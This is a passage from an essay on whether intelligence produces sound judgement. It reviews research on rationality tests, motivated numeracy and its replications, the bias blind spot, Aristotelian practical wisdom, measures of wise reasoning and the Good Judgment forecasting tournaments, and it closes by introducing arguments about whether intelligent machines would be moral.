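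Skill with numbers could be a simpler explanation, since many bias tasks involve probabilities. Erceg, Galić and Bubić found only a weak common factor behind several such tasks in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*. Numeracy and a willingness to consider opposing views together explained most of that factor. But numeracy is learned, and Stanovich would count much of it as mindware. If he is right, the disagreement is partly about whether an acquired skill should count as part of intelligence.

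A study of confidence offers better evidence that noticing is a separate ingredient. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, gave 250 people seven bias tasks, including the reflection test. People did better if they reasoned well, were generally less confident in their answers, or wanted to be surer of an answer before acting on it. Together, these three traits explained everything the tasks had in common. Someone who is easily satisfied with an answer has little reason to check it, even if she would be good at checking.

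Rationality may also be more than one thing. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports that some studies have found a single factor behind the various biases, but several others have found more than one. *Overemphasized "g"* argues that measures of bias should meet the standards of intelligence research, including reliability and good correlations with one another, before anyone treats rationality as a separate trait. The CART's developers do not expect anything like *g*. Learning the rule for interpreting medical tests will not make someone more patient with money. If rationality is several skills, a single correlation between intelligence and "rationality" is an average across some skills that are closely related to intelligence and others that hardly are.

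### How often the two come apart

Stanovich and those who share his view have always stressed the mismatches between intelligence and rationality. According to a passage on Hale's blog (2010), people with high intelligence and low rationality "should not be uncommon". How common they are depends on the correlation between the two traits, and is easy to calculate if both follow a normal distribution.

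Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that about 2% of people exceed. If intelligence and rationality have a correlation of 0.54, people with this IQ will average 2 × 0.54 = 1.08 standard deviations above the population mean in rationality. Their scores will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.54²), or 0.84, which puts the population mean 1.08/0.84 = 1.28 of these smaller standard deviations below their own average. About 10% of them will therefore be less rational than the average person.

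| Correlation | Basis | Typical rationality at IQ 130 | Chance of below-average rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | 50th percentile | 50% |
| 0.20 | Low end of Stanovich and West's range | 66th percentile | 34% |
| 0.35 | High end of that range | 76th percentile | 23% |
| 0.54 | Burgoyne and colleagues | 86th percentile | 10% |
| 0.695 | The CART | 92nd percentile | 3% |

Conversely, with a correlation of 0.54, someone two standard deviations below average in rationality has only a 10% chance of being above average in intelligence. Word Spy quotes the journalist Kurt Kleiner, who wrote in 2009 that a person with dysrationalia is almost as likely to be above average in intelligence as below it. That would be true only if the correlation were close to zero. The correlation may be that low for the car question, but it is not for rationality as the CART or Burgoyne and colleagues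 measured it.

A one-in-ten chance is enough to refute the strict version of the guarantee, but it supports fairly well the looser version, that intelligence strongly predicts good judgement. A correlation of 0.54 is large by Cohen's rule of thumb, and it means that the more intelligent of two people is also the more rational about 68% of the time.

But being more rational than average is a low standard. Burgoyne and colleagues' subjects got an average of 2.33 out of seven conjunction problems right, when guessing between the two answers to each problem would have averaged 3.5. In their model, the correlation between general intelligence and this test is 0.45, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.93. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, should therefore score about 2.33 + 2 × 0.45 × 1.93, or 4 out of 7. This estimate is rough because the scores were bunched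 towards the bottom, but it is far above most people's scores and only slightly above what guessing would give.

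## Whether intelligence helps people defend what they already believe

Stanovich holds that intelligence often fails to remove bias. Some researchers go further and say it makes bias worse, because clever people are better at finding support for their own side. Thielicke thought this of intelligent Germans under the Nazis, and Conan Doyle's defence of mediums seems to be an example. If this is generally true, it is a stronger objection to the argument that intelligence guarantees sound judgement than the fact that intelligent people sometimes fail to think. They would be using their intelligence when it matters, as the argument's third premise requires, and their views would be more one-sided as a result.

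Stanovich and West's experiment on dangerous cars does not support the stronger claim that intelligence helps people defend what they already believe, because the abler students showed no more myside bias (producing and weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes) than the others. The best-known evidence for that claim comes from an experiment about skin cream and guns.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

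For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults in spring 2013 to interpret the results of an invented study. They also measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the inclination to use it, with nine questions that included the bat-and-ball problem and the two questions usually asked with it. The average score was 3.7 out of nine.

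Some people read about a study in which researchers gave a new cream to one group of patients with skin rashes and nothing to another, then counted how many in each group had got better or worse two weeks later.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 83.6% |

The subjects saw only the four counts and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The last column shows that patients did better without the cream. But most people take one of two shortcuts with such tables. They compare 223 with 75 and see that most users improved, or they compare 223 with 107 and see that more users than non-users improved. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

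Other subjects saw the same four numbers as data about cities. One group of cities had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and the other had not. The columns showed how many cities in each group had seen crime fall or rise in the following year. With these headings, the correct conclusion is that the ban made crime worse, though a hasty reader will think it worked. For half the subjects on each topic, the researchers swapped the two column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

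Across all four versions, 59% of people got the problem wrong. With the skin cream, politics made no difference but numeracy helped a great deal, and 75% of the most numerate tenth were right. Politics did matter with the gun ban. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare typical liberal Democrats with typical conservative Republicans. Among less numerate people, with three numeracy questions right, partisans who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans who would not. Among highly numerate people, with seven right, the gap was 45 points.

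The model also estimates how much the highly numerate gained over the less numerate in each situation.

| | When the correct answer suited their politics | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 points | +11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 points | +3 points |

Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that numerate people tend to do the calculation when their first impression is unwelcome. A numerate liberal who glances at the table and thinks that the ban reduced crime stops there. If her first impression is that the ban increased crime, she looks for a mistake, works out the rates and finds one. A less numerate liberal may be just as reluctant to accept the unwelcome answer, but is less able to see what is wrong with it. Less numerate people did worse than numerate people even when their own party's answer was correct, so people were evidently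 looking at the numbers and not all simply ticking that answer.

Averaged across the two situations, highly numerate liberals were about 22 percentage points more likely to be right than less numerate liberals, and highly numerate conservatives were about 12 points more likely to be right than less numerate conservatives. The gap between the parties was wider among highly numerate people because, within each party, their advantage over less numerate people was larger in one situation than in the other. So even taken at face value, the experiment shows that ability increased bias but still improved accuracy.

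A philosophical critique, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), objects that Kahan's mechanism isn't motivated reasoning, because politics affect only whether people start to reason. The liberal who recalculates does the sum correctly. The objection to the term is fair, but someone who checks only unwelcome results will still keep all the mistakes that please her, and over the years her beliefs will become more one-sided than the evidence.

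### Why being wrong could be rational

Kahan and colleagues deny that such people are being stupid, or even irrational. Imagine a teacher in a town where nearly everyone thinks that gun bans increase crime. If she is wrong about this, it hardly affects her, because her one vote will not decide the law and her opinion will not change the crime rate. But if she says at a neighbour's barbecue that bans work, she may lose friends, and perhaps her standing at the school. She has much more to gain from agreeing with her neighbours than from being right. Kahan and colleagues use the term "identity-protective" for reasoning that keeps people in agreement with their group, and they expect the most able people to do it best.

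If all the teacher's fellow citizens reason as she does, the country will be slow to learn which laws reduce crime, and everyone will suffer for it. She cannot prevent this by changing her own mind, so her incentive stays the same. Kahan and colleagues compare the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal on shared land, but together they ruin the land.

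If Kahan and colleagues are right, teaching people more science or better reasoning will not end such disputes and might sharpen them. They would instead try to keep factual questions from becoming signs of group loyalty. They stress that few questions ever become so. Americans of both parties agree, for example, that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and Kahan and colleagues expect more able people to judge such questions better.

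The argument explains what people say better than what they believe. The teacher could keep her friends by staying quiet, as Paulsen's employees did, while privately accepting the evidence. Perhaps sincere agreement is easier to keep up than pretence, but Kahan's experiment did not test that. Its subjects also answered an online survey that their neighbours would never see, so the habit would have to persist even when it gained them nothing. The belief is also rational only instrumentally, not epistemically. Finally, the argument does not cover people like Paulos, who had no group to please and lost heavily by being wrong.

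### Attempts to repeat the result

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four early follow-up studies that reproduced the effect, including one by Kahan and Ellen Peters with 1,596 people and an Australian one on climate change. In their own study, they gave 746 people, most of them British, the same numbers, presented as data on whether a strict immigration policy reduced radicalisation. People again did better when the answer suited their outlook, but the gap was no wider among the highly numerate. They had planned for 1,600 subjects but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest difference.

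Kahan has complained about small samples before. In 2017 Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported that they had failed to replicate the effect. The blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* reproduces the e-mails that followed. Kahan objected that they had tested too few people, with too few conservatives and too little variation in numeracy, to find the effect even if it existed. Ballarini agreed that these differences probably explained the result. Sloman stood by the paper because each subject had solved more problems than Kahan's had and the pattern had gone in the opposite direction.

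Kahan was right about the numbers. In the original experiment, the partisan gap was 20 points wider among highly numerate people than among less numerate people, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size. The original sample was 1,111 people, while a reader of the blog gives Ballarini and Sloman's as 55. With so few, the margin would have been about 16 × √(1,111 / 55), or 72 points, if each person had answered one problem. Extra problems per person would have narrowed it, but probably not enough to detect a 20-point difference. The original result is also imprecise, since its margin means the true difference may have been only 4 points.

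Larger studies have since had enough statistical power to settle the question. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance and tested 3,000 people. They found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the influence of politics, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024).

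Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) give the most direct answer to Kahan in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. Each of their 2,355 subjects saw Kahan's numbers presented as data on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more likely to be right, and this advantage was almost exactly the same whether the correct answer suited their politics (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110).

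On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was even reversed. A congenial answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy, but by 2 points among those above it. That difference could be due to chance, as could the result for taxation, the only issue that leaned in Kahan's direction. Besides their own study, Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful replication by an independent team, three mixed results (including Persson's) and six failures. Their count is less favourable to Kahan than Connor's, but it includes several later studies.

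Politics does not always influence how people read such tables, either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a version of the experiment in which 1,114 people read invented data on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and a drug. Democrats and Republicans gave much the same answers throughout.

### Politics or prior belief

Even where politics seems to affect reasoning, the cause may be prior beliefs rather than group loyalty. Liberals and conservatives belong to different groups, but they usually also hold different beliefs about guns. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that prior beliefs can affect reasoning without any wish to please a group. Most of the earlier experiments could not separate the two influences.

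The distinction matters because relying on prior beliefs can be sensible. Suppose a woman has good reasons to be 80% sure that gun bans reduce crime, and that her first impression of a table like Kahan's is right 70% of the time. Of 100 sound studies, she can expect 80 to show that bans reduce crime and 20 to show that they increase it. Her first impression will be "reduces" for 62 of them (56 of the 80 and, by mistake, 6 of the 20), and it will be right 90% of the time. It will be "increases" for the other 38, and right for only 14 of those, or 37%. If her time is limited, she should check the surprising results and accept the others. Kahan and colleagues observed this behaviour in numerate partisans, and it can be explained without party loyalty. This defence is much weaker if she took her 80% from her party without looking at any evidence.

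In three studies, Tappin and colleagues measured people's prior beliefs and controlled for them. Political identity still had an effect, but it was no larger in more sophisticated thinkers. The effect of prior beliefs did fairly consistently increase with sophistication. A weaker version of the claim may therefore be true, that abler people give more weight to what they already believe.

Yu and Opfer found something similar among 1,000 American adults. Numeracy did not increase the influence of political identity, but more numerate people had a bigger advantage when the data agreed with their earlier opinion. This was true even of the skin cream, which 57% of people expected to make rashes worse. Party correlated only weakly with opinion on guns (0.24). Kahan's data contain a hint of the same effect. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to be right when the correct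 answer was that the gun ban increased crime, and Kahan and colleagues suspected that many people in both parties expected the ban to fail.

This evidence is not strong. Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis of prior opinions. In their data, numerate people also did worse than others whenever the correct answer was "decreases", whether the question was about rashes or crime. Neither politics nor skill with numbers can easily explain this. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same effect of prior beliefs in a larger, more representative sample and found no sign of it.

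When Yu and Opfer showed the proportions as shaded lines instead of a table of counts, accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and the gain was about the same for guns as for skin cream. Some of the apparent stubbornness in these experiments is probably difficulty with fractions.

Nearly all these studies use a single puzzle, so a different kind of test is valuable. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) had 504 people in the United Kingdom rate 4,963 news messages between them. People favoured messages that suited their views, on political and other topics. This tendency was probably related only weakly, if at all, to cognitive reflection or to inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more, while the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive. Ben Tappin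 worked on three of these critical studies, so they are not fully independent, but Persson's and Connor's teams reached similar conclusions without him.

### The bias blind spot

People also tend to think that others are more biased than they are themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Stanovich and Russell Meserve described several biases to students and asked them how prone they were to each, and how prone the average person was. The blind spot was slightly larger among students with higher SAT scores and better results on the bat-and-ball questions.

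The New Yorker reported this under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", as evidence that clever people are more prone to bias. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out the mistake. The study states twice that most biases are weaker in more intelligent people. It found only that intelligence does not reduce this particular bias, which concerns how people rate themselves.

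Not everyone can be less biased than average, but people with an IQ of 130 could be, and they may then be right to say so. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested whether intelligence is linked to the blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. They gave their subjects a short intelligence test, whereas earlier studies had relied on the SAT scores that students reported. In both experiments, intelligence scores correlated with the blind spot at 0.20, which means that the more intelligent of two people has the larger blind spot about 56 times in 100. One of the earlier studies had found no link with verbal SAT scores and a slight link in the opposite direction with mathematical ones.

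The second experiment also tested people on six of the biases they had rated. Higher scorers were less prone to three of them, including anchoring, for which Stanovich and West had found no such advantage. So abler people had some grounds for their confidence, but they did not seem to know where it was justified. People who claimed to be unusually resistant to anchoring, for example, were no more resistant than others. Such claims matched performance only for the halo effect (judging attractive people too favourably). Mandel and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that the blind spot reflects real insight.

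They also doubt that it is much of a failing. In these studies, people read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people generally, then rate how biased the average respondent is. A cooperative reader will repeat what the researchers have just said. The description gives no such guidance about the reader personally, so self-ratings should be lower on average and more varied, and they were. In the first experiment, 74% of people rated others above the middle of the scale, while 50% rated themselves that high. In an older study, people rated one of their parents as no more biased than themselves on most items, which suggests that the difference shrinks when they have a real person in mind.

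This explanation does not account for why the difference should be larger in abler people. Mandel's experiments don't settle that either, because they gave different results. In the first, higher scorers rated themselves as less biased than lower scorers did, and in the second they rated other people as more biased. The correlation is small and unstable, so the blind spot is poor evidence that intelligence makes people blind to their faults, though it is better evidence that intelligence does not make them notice those faults.

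The same is true of politics. Stagnaro's numerate subjects read the data more accurately than the others, but they were no more impartial. Having the correct answer suit their politics helped them just as much as it helped the others. The claim that ability generally makes people more partial now rests mainly on Kahan's early results.

The claim probably seems truer than it is because clever people's mistakes are more memorable. Conan Doyle left an elaborate theory, while a less clever believer in seances could simply ignore Houdini. The experiments cannot rule out that ability does more harm over a longer time, because they only record how people read a table or a news item in a few minutes. Conan Doyle had years to improve his theory and persuade others of it.

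## Wisdom and good forecasting: what they require beyond intelligence

Conan Doyle used his ability to defend mediums, but it would have served him equally well in exposing them. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle calls this ability cleverness, the power to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. A clever bad man deliberates correctly in the sense that his calculations get him what he wanted, but what he gets is a great evil.

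Practical wisdom requires good ends as well as cleverness. Suppose two brothers, equally good with money, take turns managing their elderly mother's savings. The older brother tries to keep her comfortable, the younger tries to leave as much as possible for himself, and both succeed. Both are clever, but only the older one is practically wise. Aristotle thought that wickedness also makes people mistaken about the starting points of action, so the younger brother would misjudge the situation too. He might sincerely believe that a woman of her age needs very little.

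Virtue also requires practical wisdom. Children and animals can be brave or gentle by nature, but Aristotle says these qualities can do harm without reason, just as a strong body that cannot see falls heavily when it stumbles. A kind daughter would do harm if she let her mother give money to every charity that telephoned. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without being good.

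This sounds circular, since a person would need each quality to acquire the other. Aristotle seems to answer that people start with cleverness and some natural good qualities, which mature together through experience. He thought young people could be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because mathematics deals in abstractions, while practical wisdom depends on particulars that take years to learn. For example, a cook who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, is less useful than one who knows only that chicken is healthy.

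Kant made a similar point about particulars, but Aristotle's point about ends is a separate objection to the argument that intelligence guarantees sound judgement. It contradicts the first premise, that judging consists only in doing certain mental tasks well. Someone could save the premise by saying that good judgement concerns only means, but then the younger brother would have good judgement too. Aristotle's claim that wickedness always deceives the wicked is less convincing. Göring's frank account of how leaders talk a people into war suggests that some people pursue bad ends knowing they are bad.

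### Sternberg on balance

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg, who edited the collection on smart people's stupidity that Golob quotes, also defines wisdom partly by its ends. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 paper by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, summarises his balance theory, which holds that wise people use their knowledge and skills for the common good by balancing their own interests, other people's and society's, over both the short and the long term. The elder brother has to balance such interests when his mother wants to stay in her own house, his sister lives too far away to help, and the money may have to last another twenty years.

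On this theory, foolishness is a failure of balance, so a highly intelligent person can still be foolish. Sternberg thinks that able people are especially at risk because success leads them to believe that they know everything, can do whatever they like, will come to no harm and are the centre of the world. Paulos's offer to help the head of WorldCom with his press releases shows a little of this thinking. There is little evidence that intelligence itself is to blame. Mandel found that abler people have a slightly larger bias blind spot, which fits the theory, but the correlation was only 0.20, and years of success could make people of any ability overconfident.

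Johnson and colleagues suggest that even a selfish person may often do best by serving the common good, because people deal with the same partners repeatedly and have reputations to protect. If so, a clever person would act wisely in some cases even without virtue. This reasoning would not apply to the younger brother, because his mother will never look at the accounts.

### How psychologists score wise reasoning

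Psychologists who wanted to measure wisdom began by asking the public what it was. In a 1985 study by Sternberg, participants thought wise and intelligent people were equally good at reasoning and solving problems, but they associated only wise people with sagacity, which includes knowing when to listen to others (Grossmann, 2023).

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, measures wisdom by how people reason about conflicts. Participants read a newspaper article about a dispute in society, or a letter to an advice column, and describe how they think the conflict will develop and why. As Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, explain, trained raters then score each answer on six things:

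- whether it considers the points of view of the people involved
- whether it recognises that circumstances may change
- whether it allows for several outcomes instead of insisting on one
- whether it looks for a compromise
- whether it admits the limits of what the speaker knows
- whether it expects or values an eventual resolution

Suppose the letter comes from a woman whose sister has stopped speaking to her over a will. The answer "The sister is greedy and will come crawling back" would score badly on nearly every criterion. Someone answering well might ask how the sister sees the will, say that the quarrel could ease or worsen, and point out that the letter gives only one side.

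Other researchers use questionnaires in which people describe their own wisdom, and the link with intelligence depends on the method. In a summary for general readers, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier report that intelligence is unrelated to how wisely people say they think and act in daily life, but that intelligent people tend to give wiser advice on hard dilemmas. This resembles the gap between typical and maximal performance, though self-reports are weak evidence of what people typically do. Acquired knowledge also matters more for wisdom than skill at solving unfamiliar problems, which fits Aristotle's view that practical wisdom requires experience.

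Dong and colleagues add that wisdom seems to require only average intelligence, and that beyond this level intelligence "ceases to matter". That would count against the hope that enough intelligence eventually produces good judgement. But a weak link with intelligence is easy to miss among people of above-average ability, such as Stanovich's students.

Wise reasoning also seems to go with a better life. In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann and others studied a random sample of Americans and found that those who reasoned more wisely about conflicts were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. The link with well-being remained after they controlled for social and economic circumstances, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was not associated with well-being in the same sample, although Deary's figures link it to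 a longer life.

These are correlations, and contented people may find it easier to see the other side of a quarrel. The result also depends on the measure. *Looking Beyond Linear* (Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, 2022) cites a study that scored people's insight into their own lives, by asking about their strengths and weaknesses as a friend, and found no correlation with well-being. Some researchers think that staying happy through bad times is part of wisdom, while others expect wise people to be less happy because they look hard at the darker side of life.

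### Other people's problems and one's own

*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people are wiser about others' lives than about their own. It introduces them with the cases of the biblical King Solomon and Solomon Wachtler, a former chief judge of New York's highest court. Wachtler wrote landmark opinions on protecting people from abusive spouses, but later went to prison after pleading guilty to harassing his former mistress and threatening to kidnap her daughter.

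In the first study, 104 University of Michigan students, all in relationships, imagined a partner confessing to sleeping with a close friend. Half imagined this of their own partner and half of their best friend's partner. They thought about how the relationship would develop, then answered questions about how far they wanted more information, looked for compromise and considered other people's perspectives. Raters also counted how many different outcomes the students foresaw. On a combined score with an average near zero, students thinking about a friend averaged 0.49 and those thinking about themselves averaged −0.51. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a student thinking about a friend would outscore one thinking about themselves about 79 times in 100.

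Part of this difference may arise because people know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, and so have good reason to want more information. The second experiment helps to answer this objection. Some of the 120 students thought about their own partner's infidelity using "I" and "me", while others used their own name and "he" or "she". Both groups knew their own relationships equally well, but those who used their names reasoned more wisely, about as wisely as students thinking about a friend.

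In the third experiment, 469 American adults, aged 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, reasoned about a betrayal by a friend or relative. They again reasoned more wisely about somebody else's trouble than their own, but the effect was much smaller, accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores, compared with 12% in the second experiment and 25% in the first. Referring to oneself by name still helped, though it may not have closed the gap completely.

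The older adults were no wiser than the younger ones about their own problems or those of people close to them, though earlier research had found older adults wiser about the conflicts of strangers. Aristotle advised attending to the opinions of experienced older people even when they cannot prove them. His advice may hold best when the older person consulted has no stake in the matter.

All three experiments asked people to imagine a betrayal. Someone who has just discovered a real one might reason considerably worse.

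### Whether the scales reward moderate talk

Someone could score well on these measures by sounding agreeable. In their second experiment, Grossmann and Kross gave credit for agreeing that people in such a situation should put the relationship before their personal interests. A student who said she would leave a man who had slept with her friend would lose marks, though leaving might be her wisest choice. Compromise is often wise, but a scale that always rewards it cannot be used to identify when it is a mistake.

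The scale's treatment of doubt is also a problem. Grossmann and Kross asked people how certain they were of their answers, assuming that a wise person would be less certain. In the third experiment these ratings were almost unrelated to the rest of the scale, so the researchers dropped them. Most definitions of wisdom include knowing the limits of one's knowledge as a central part, yet people who talked wisely were about as certain of their answers as everyone else.

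The objection does not fully succeed. Dong and colleagues report that openness to experience, not agreeableness, is the personality trait associated with wisdom on both kinds of measure. The public also distinguishes wisdom from niceness. The University of Waterloo's *People seen as wise share these characteristics, according to a new study* reports that people around the world judge others' wisdom more by whether they reflect and think logically than by their concern for others, and that warmth does not make up for a lack of reflection. But this finding concerns who looks wise. Raters of wise reasoning score how people go about predicting the course of a conflict, not whether the prediction is correct.

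### Whether wisdom varies by culture

A scale that rewards compromise might also favour cultures that value harmony. Grossmann, Karasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, interviewed random samples of people from the American Midwest and Tokyo, expecting the Japanese to be keener to avoid conflict. Younger and middle-aged Japanese used more wise-reasoning strategies than Americans of the same age, which could mean that they were wiser or that the scale favoured their social norms.

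The results for older people make the second explanation less convincing. Older Japanese had a smaller advantage on conflicts between individuals, and older Americans did better on conflicts between groups. If the scale simply rewarded the Japanese for good manners, older Japanese should have benefited too. Even so, the results of the experiments on infidelity and betrayal may not apply everywhere. Grossmann and Kross left Asian Americans out of their third experiment, partly because people from some Asian cultures habitually view themselves from a distance.

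### The forecasting tournaments

Forecasting avoids some of these difficulties because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. It is a narrower skill than wisdom and closer to what Aristotle called cleverness, since an accurate forecast of a famine is as useful to a speculator as to a relief agency. But forecasting is a large part of judging well, and intelligence ought to help people do it.

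In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set up a competition between five university teams to predict world events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 2012. They gave probabilities and could change them until the question closed. Questions stayed open for about three months on average.

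The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening. If it happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, her score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst score, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions will score 0.5.

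The scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*. If she believes the chance is 75% and reports 75%, she can expect 0.375. If she reports 100% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.5, the same score as someone who knows nothing and says 50%.

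*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 people who took part in both years. Their average score was 0.30, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. The table shows how various factors correlated with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a higher figure means better forecasts.

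| | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updating | Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Teamwork | Random assignment to a team | 0.30 |
| Deliberation | Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | Pattern puzzles, reflection problems and arithmetic | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | True-or-false tests on current affairs | 0.22 |
| Training | Random assignment to a short course in probability | 0.17 |
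| Open-minded thinking | A seven-item questionnaire | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that the more intelligent of two forecasters was more accurate about 57 times in 100. This understates the effect of intelligence, because the forecasters all had university degrees and, on average, scored nearly the same as MIT students on problems like the bat-and-ball one. If their intelligence varied 0.6 times as much as the general population's, as it did among Stanovich's students, the correlation in the general population would be about 0.35, and the more intelligent of two people would be more accurate about 61 times in 100. Intelligence still predicted accuracy after Mellers and colleagues controlled for training, teamwork, knowledge and open-mindedness, but it mattered less with practice. The correlation between pattern-puzzle scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to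 0.10 over the last 50.

Forecasters' behaviour during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than the traits they brought to it. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and training and teamwork for about 12%. Updating and deliberation accounted for 29%, and all these factors combined for 41%. About a third of intelligence's contribution came through updating, because more intelligent forecasters revised their forecasts more often.

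Frequent updaters had an advantage because more is known about an event as its date approaches. When the researchers looked only at people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. The updaters therefore did well because they returned to questions and used what they had learned since. Anyone could have done that, but the average participant made only 1.58 forecasts per question. Updating was a strong predictor of accuracy. Self-rated open-mindedness predicted very little, and nearly everyone claimed to be open-minded, with an average rating of 5.9 out of 7.

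The researchers tested only training and teamwork in true experiments, assigning people to them at random. After the first year, they put the 60 best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. These are the average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
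| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. If luck had put them at the top in the first year, most should have slipped back towards the average. Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that they did not in either of two later years. Some of their success probably came from working together, which the comparison cannot separate from skill.

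The teams did well under conditions Janis would have approved of. Members shared news and debated their reasons, and the researchers had taught them how to criticise constructively. They also had no superior to please, whereas Thiokol's engineers had the arguments they needed but were not free from that pressure.

### What training can change

The course in probability took less than an hour. It taught people to start by asking how often an event had happened in a set of similar cases, called a comparison class. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, illustrate this with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq certainly had weapons of mass destruction. Only 3 of 18 countries in the Middle East, about 17%, had such weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a sensible analyst would have estimated a probability above 17%, but would have needed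 strong evidence to come close to certainty. The course also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and guarding against common biases.

Over four years, trained forecasters working alone had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained ones. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which principles they had used. Those who named comparison classes were the most accurate, while using the advice on politics, such as studying the powerful players, made no clear difference. But forecasters may have used comparison classes mainly on questions with good statistics, which would have been easier to answer.

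The benefit of training did not depend much on intelligence. More intelligent people forecast better, but after the first year there was no sign that they gained more or less from the course than others. Chang and colleagues also cite a study of undergraduates learning statistics, in which the correlation between university entrance scores and improvement in reasoning was only 0.16. Both results fit Stanovich's view that much of rationality can be taught.

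In Chang's review of earlier research, telling people about biases was the cheapest teaching method and the least effective, because people must also notice when they are about to make the mistake. Teaching a procedure, such as considering why the opposite might be true, worked better. Experience alone did little. People who returned for another year of the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, though those who revised their forecasts more often usually did better.

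People who took the forecasting course outperformed untrained people at the beginning of each nine-month season and still did at the end. However, they could reread the material whenever they liked, and those who stayed on received a new version each year, so the experiment does not show how long the benefits of one lesson would last without reminders.

The training also transferred to new subjects, since every year brought at least 100 new questions, on anything from Syrian no-fly zones to Russian missile tests. But every question asked for a probability, and forecasters could see their scores. The tournaments did not test whether the same people thought of comparison classes when they bought shares or chose a surgeon. The evidence on self-distancing is even more limited. Grossmann and Kross measured its effect minutes after telling people to use their own names, and did not check whether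 they remembered to do it in their next real quarrel.

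## Arguments about whether highly intelligent machines would be wise

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument against this assumption. His argument is relevant to wisdom to the extent that wisdom requires good aims.

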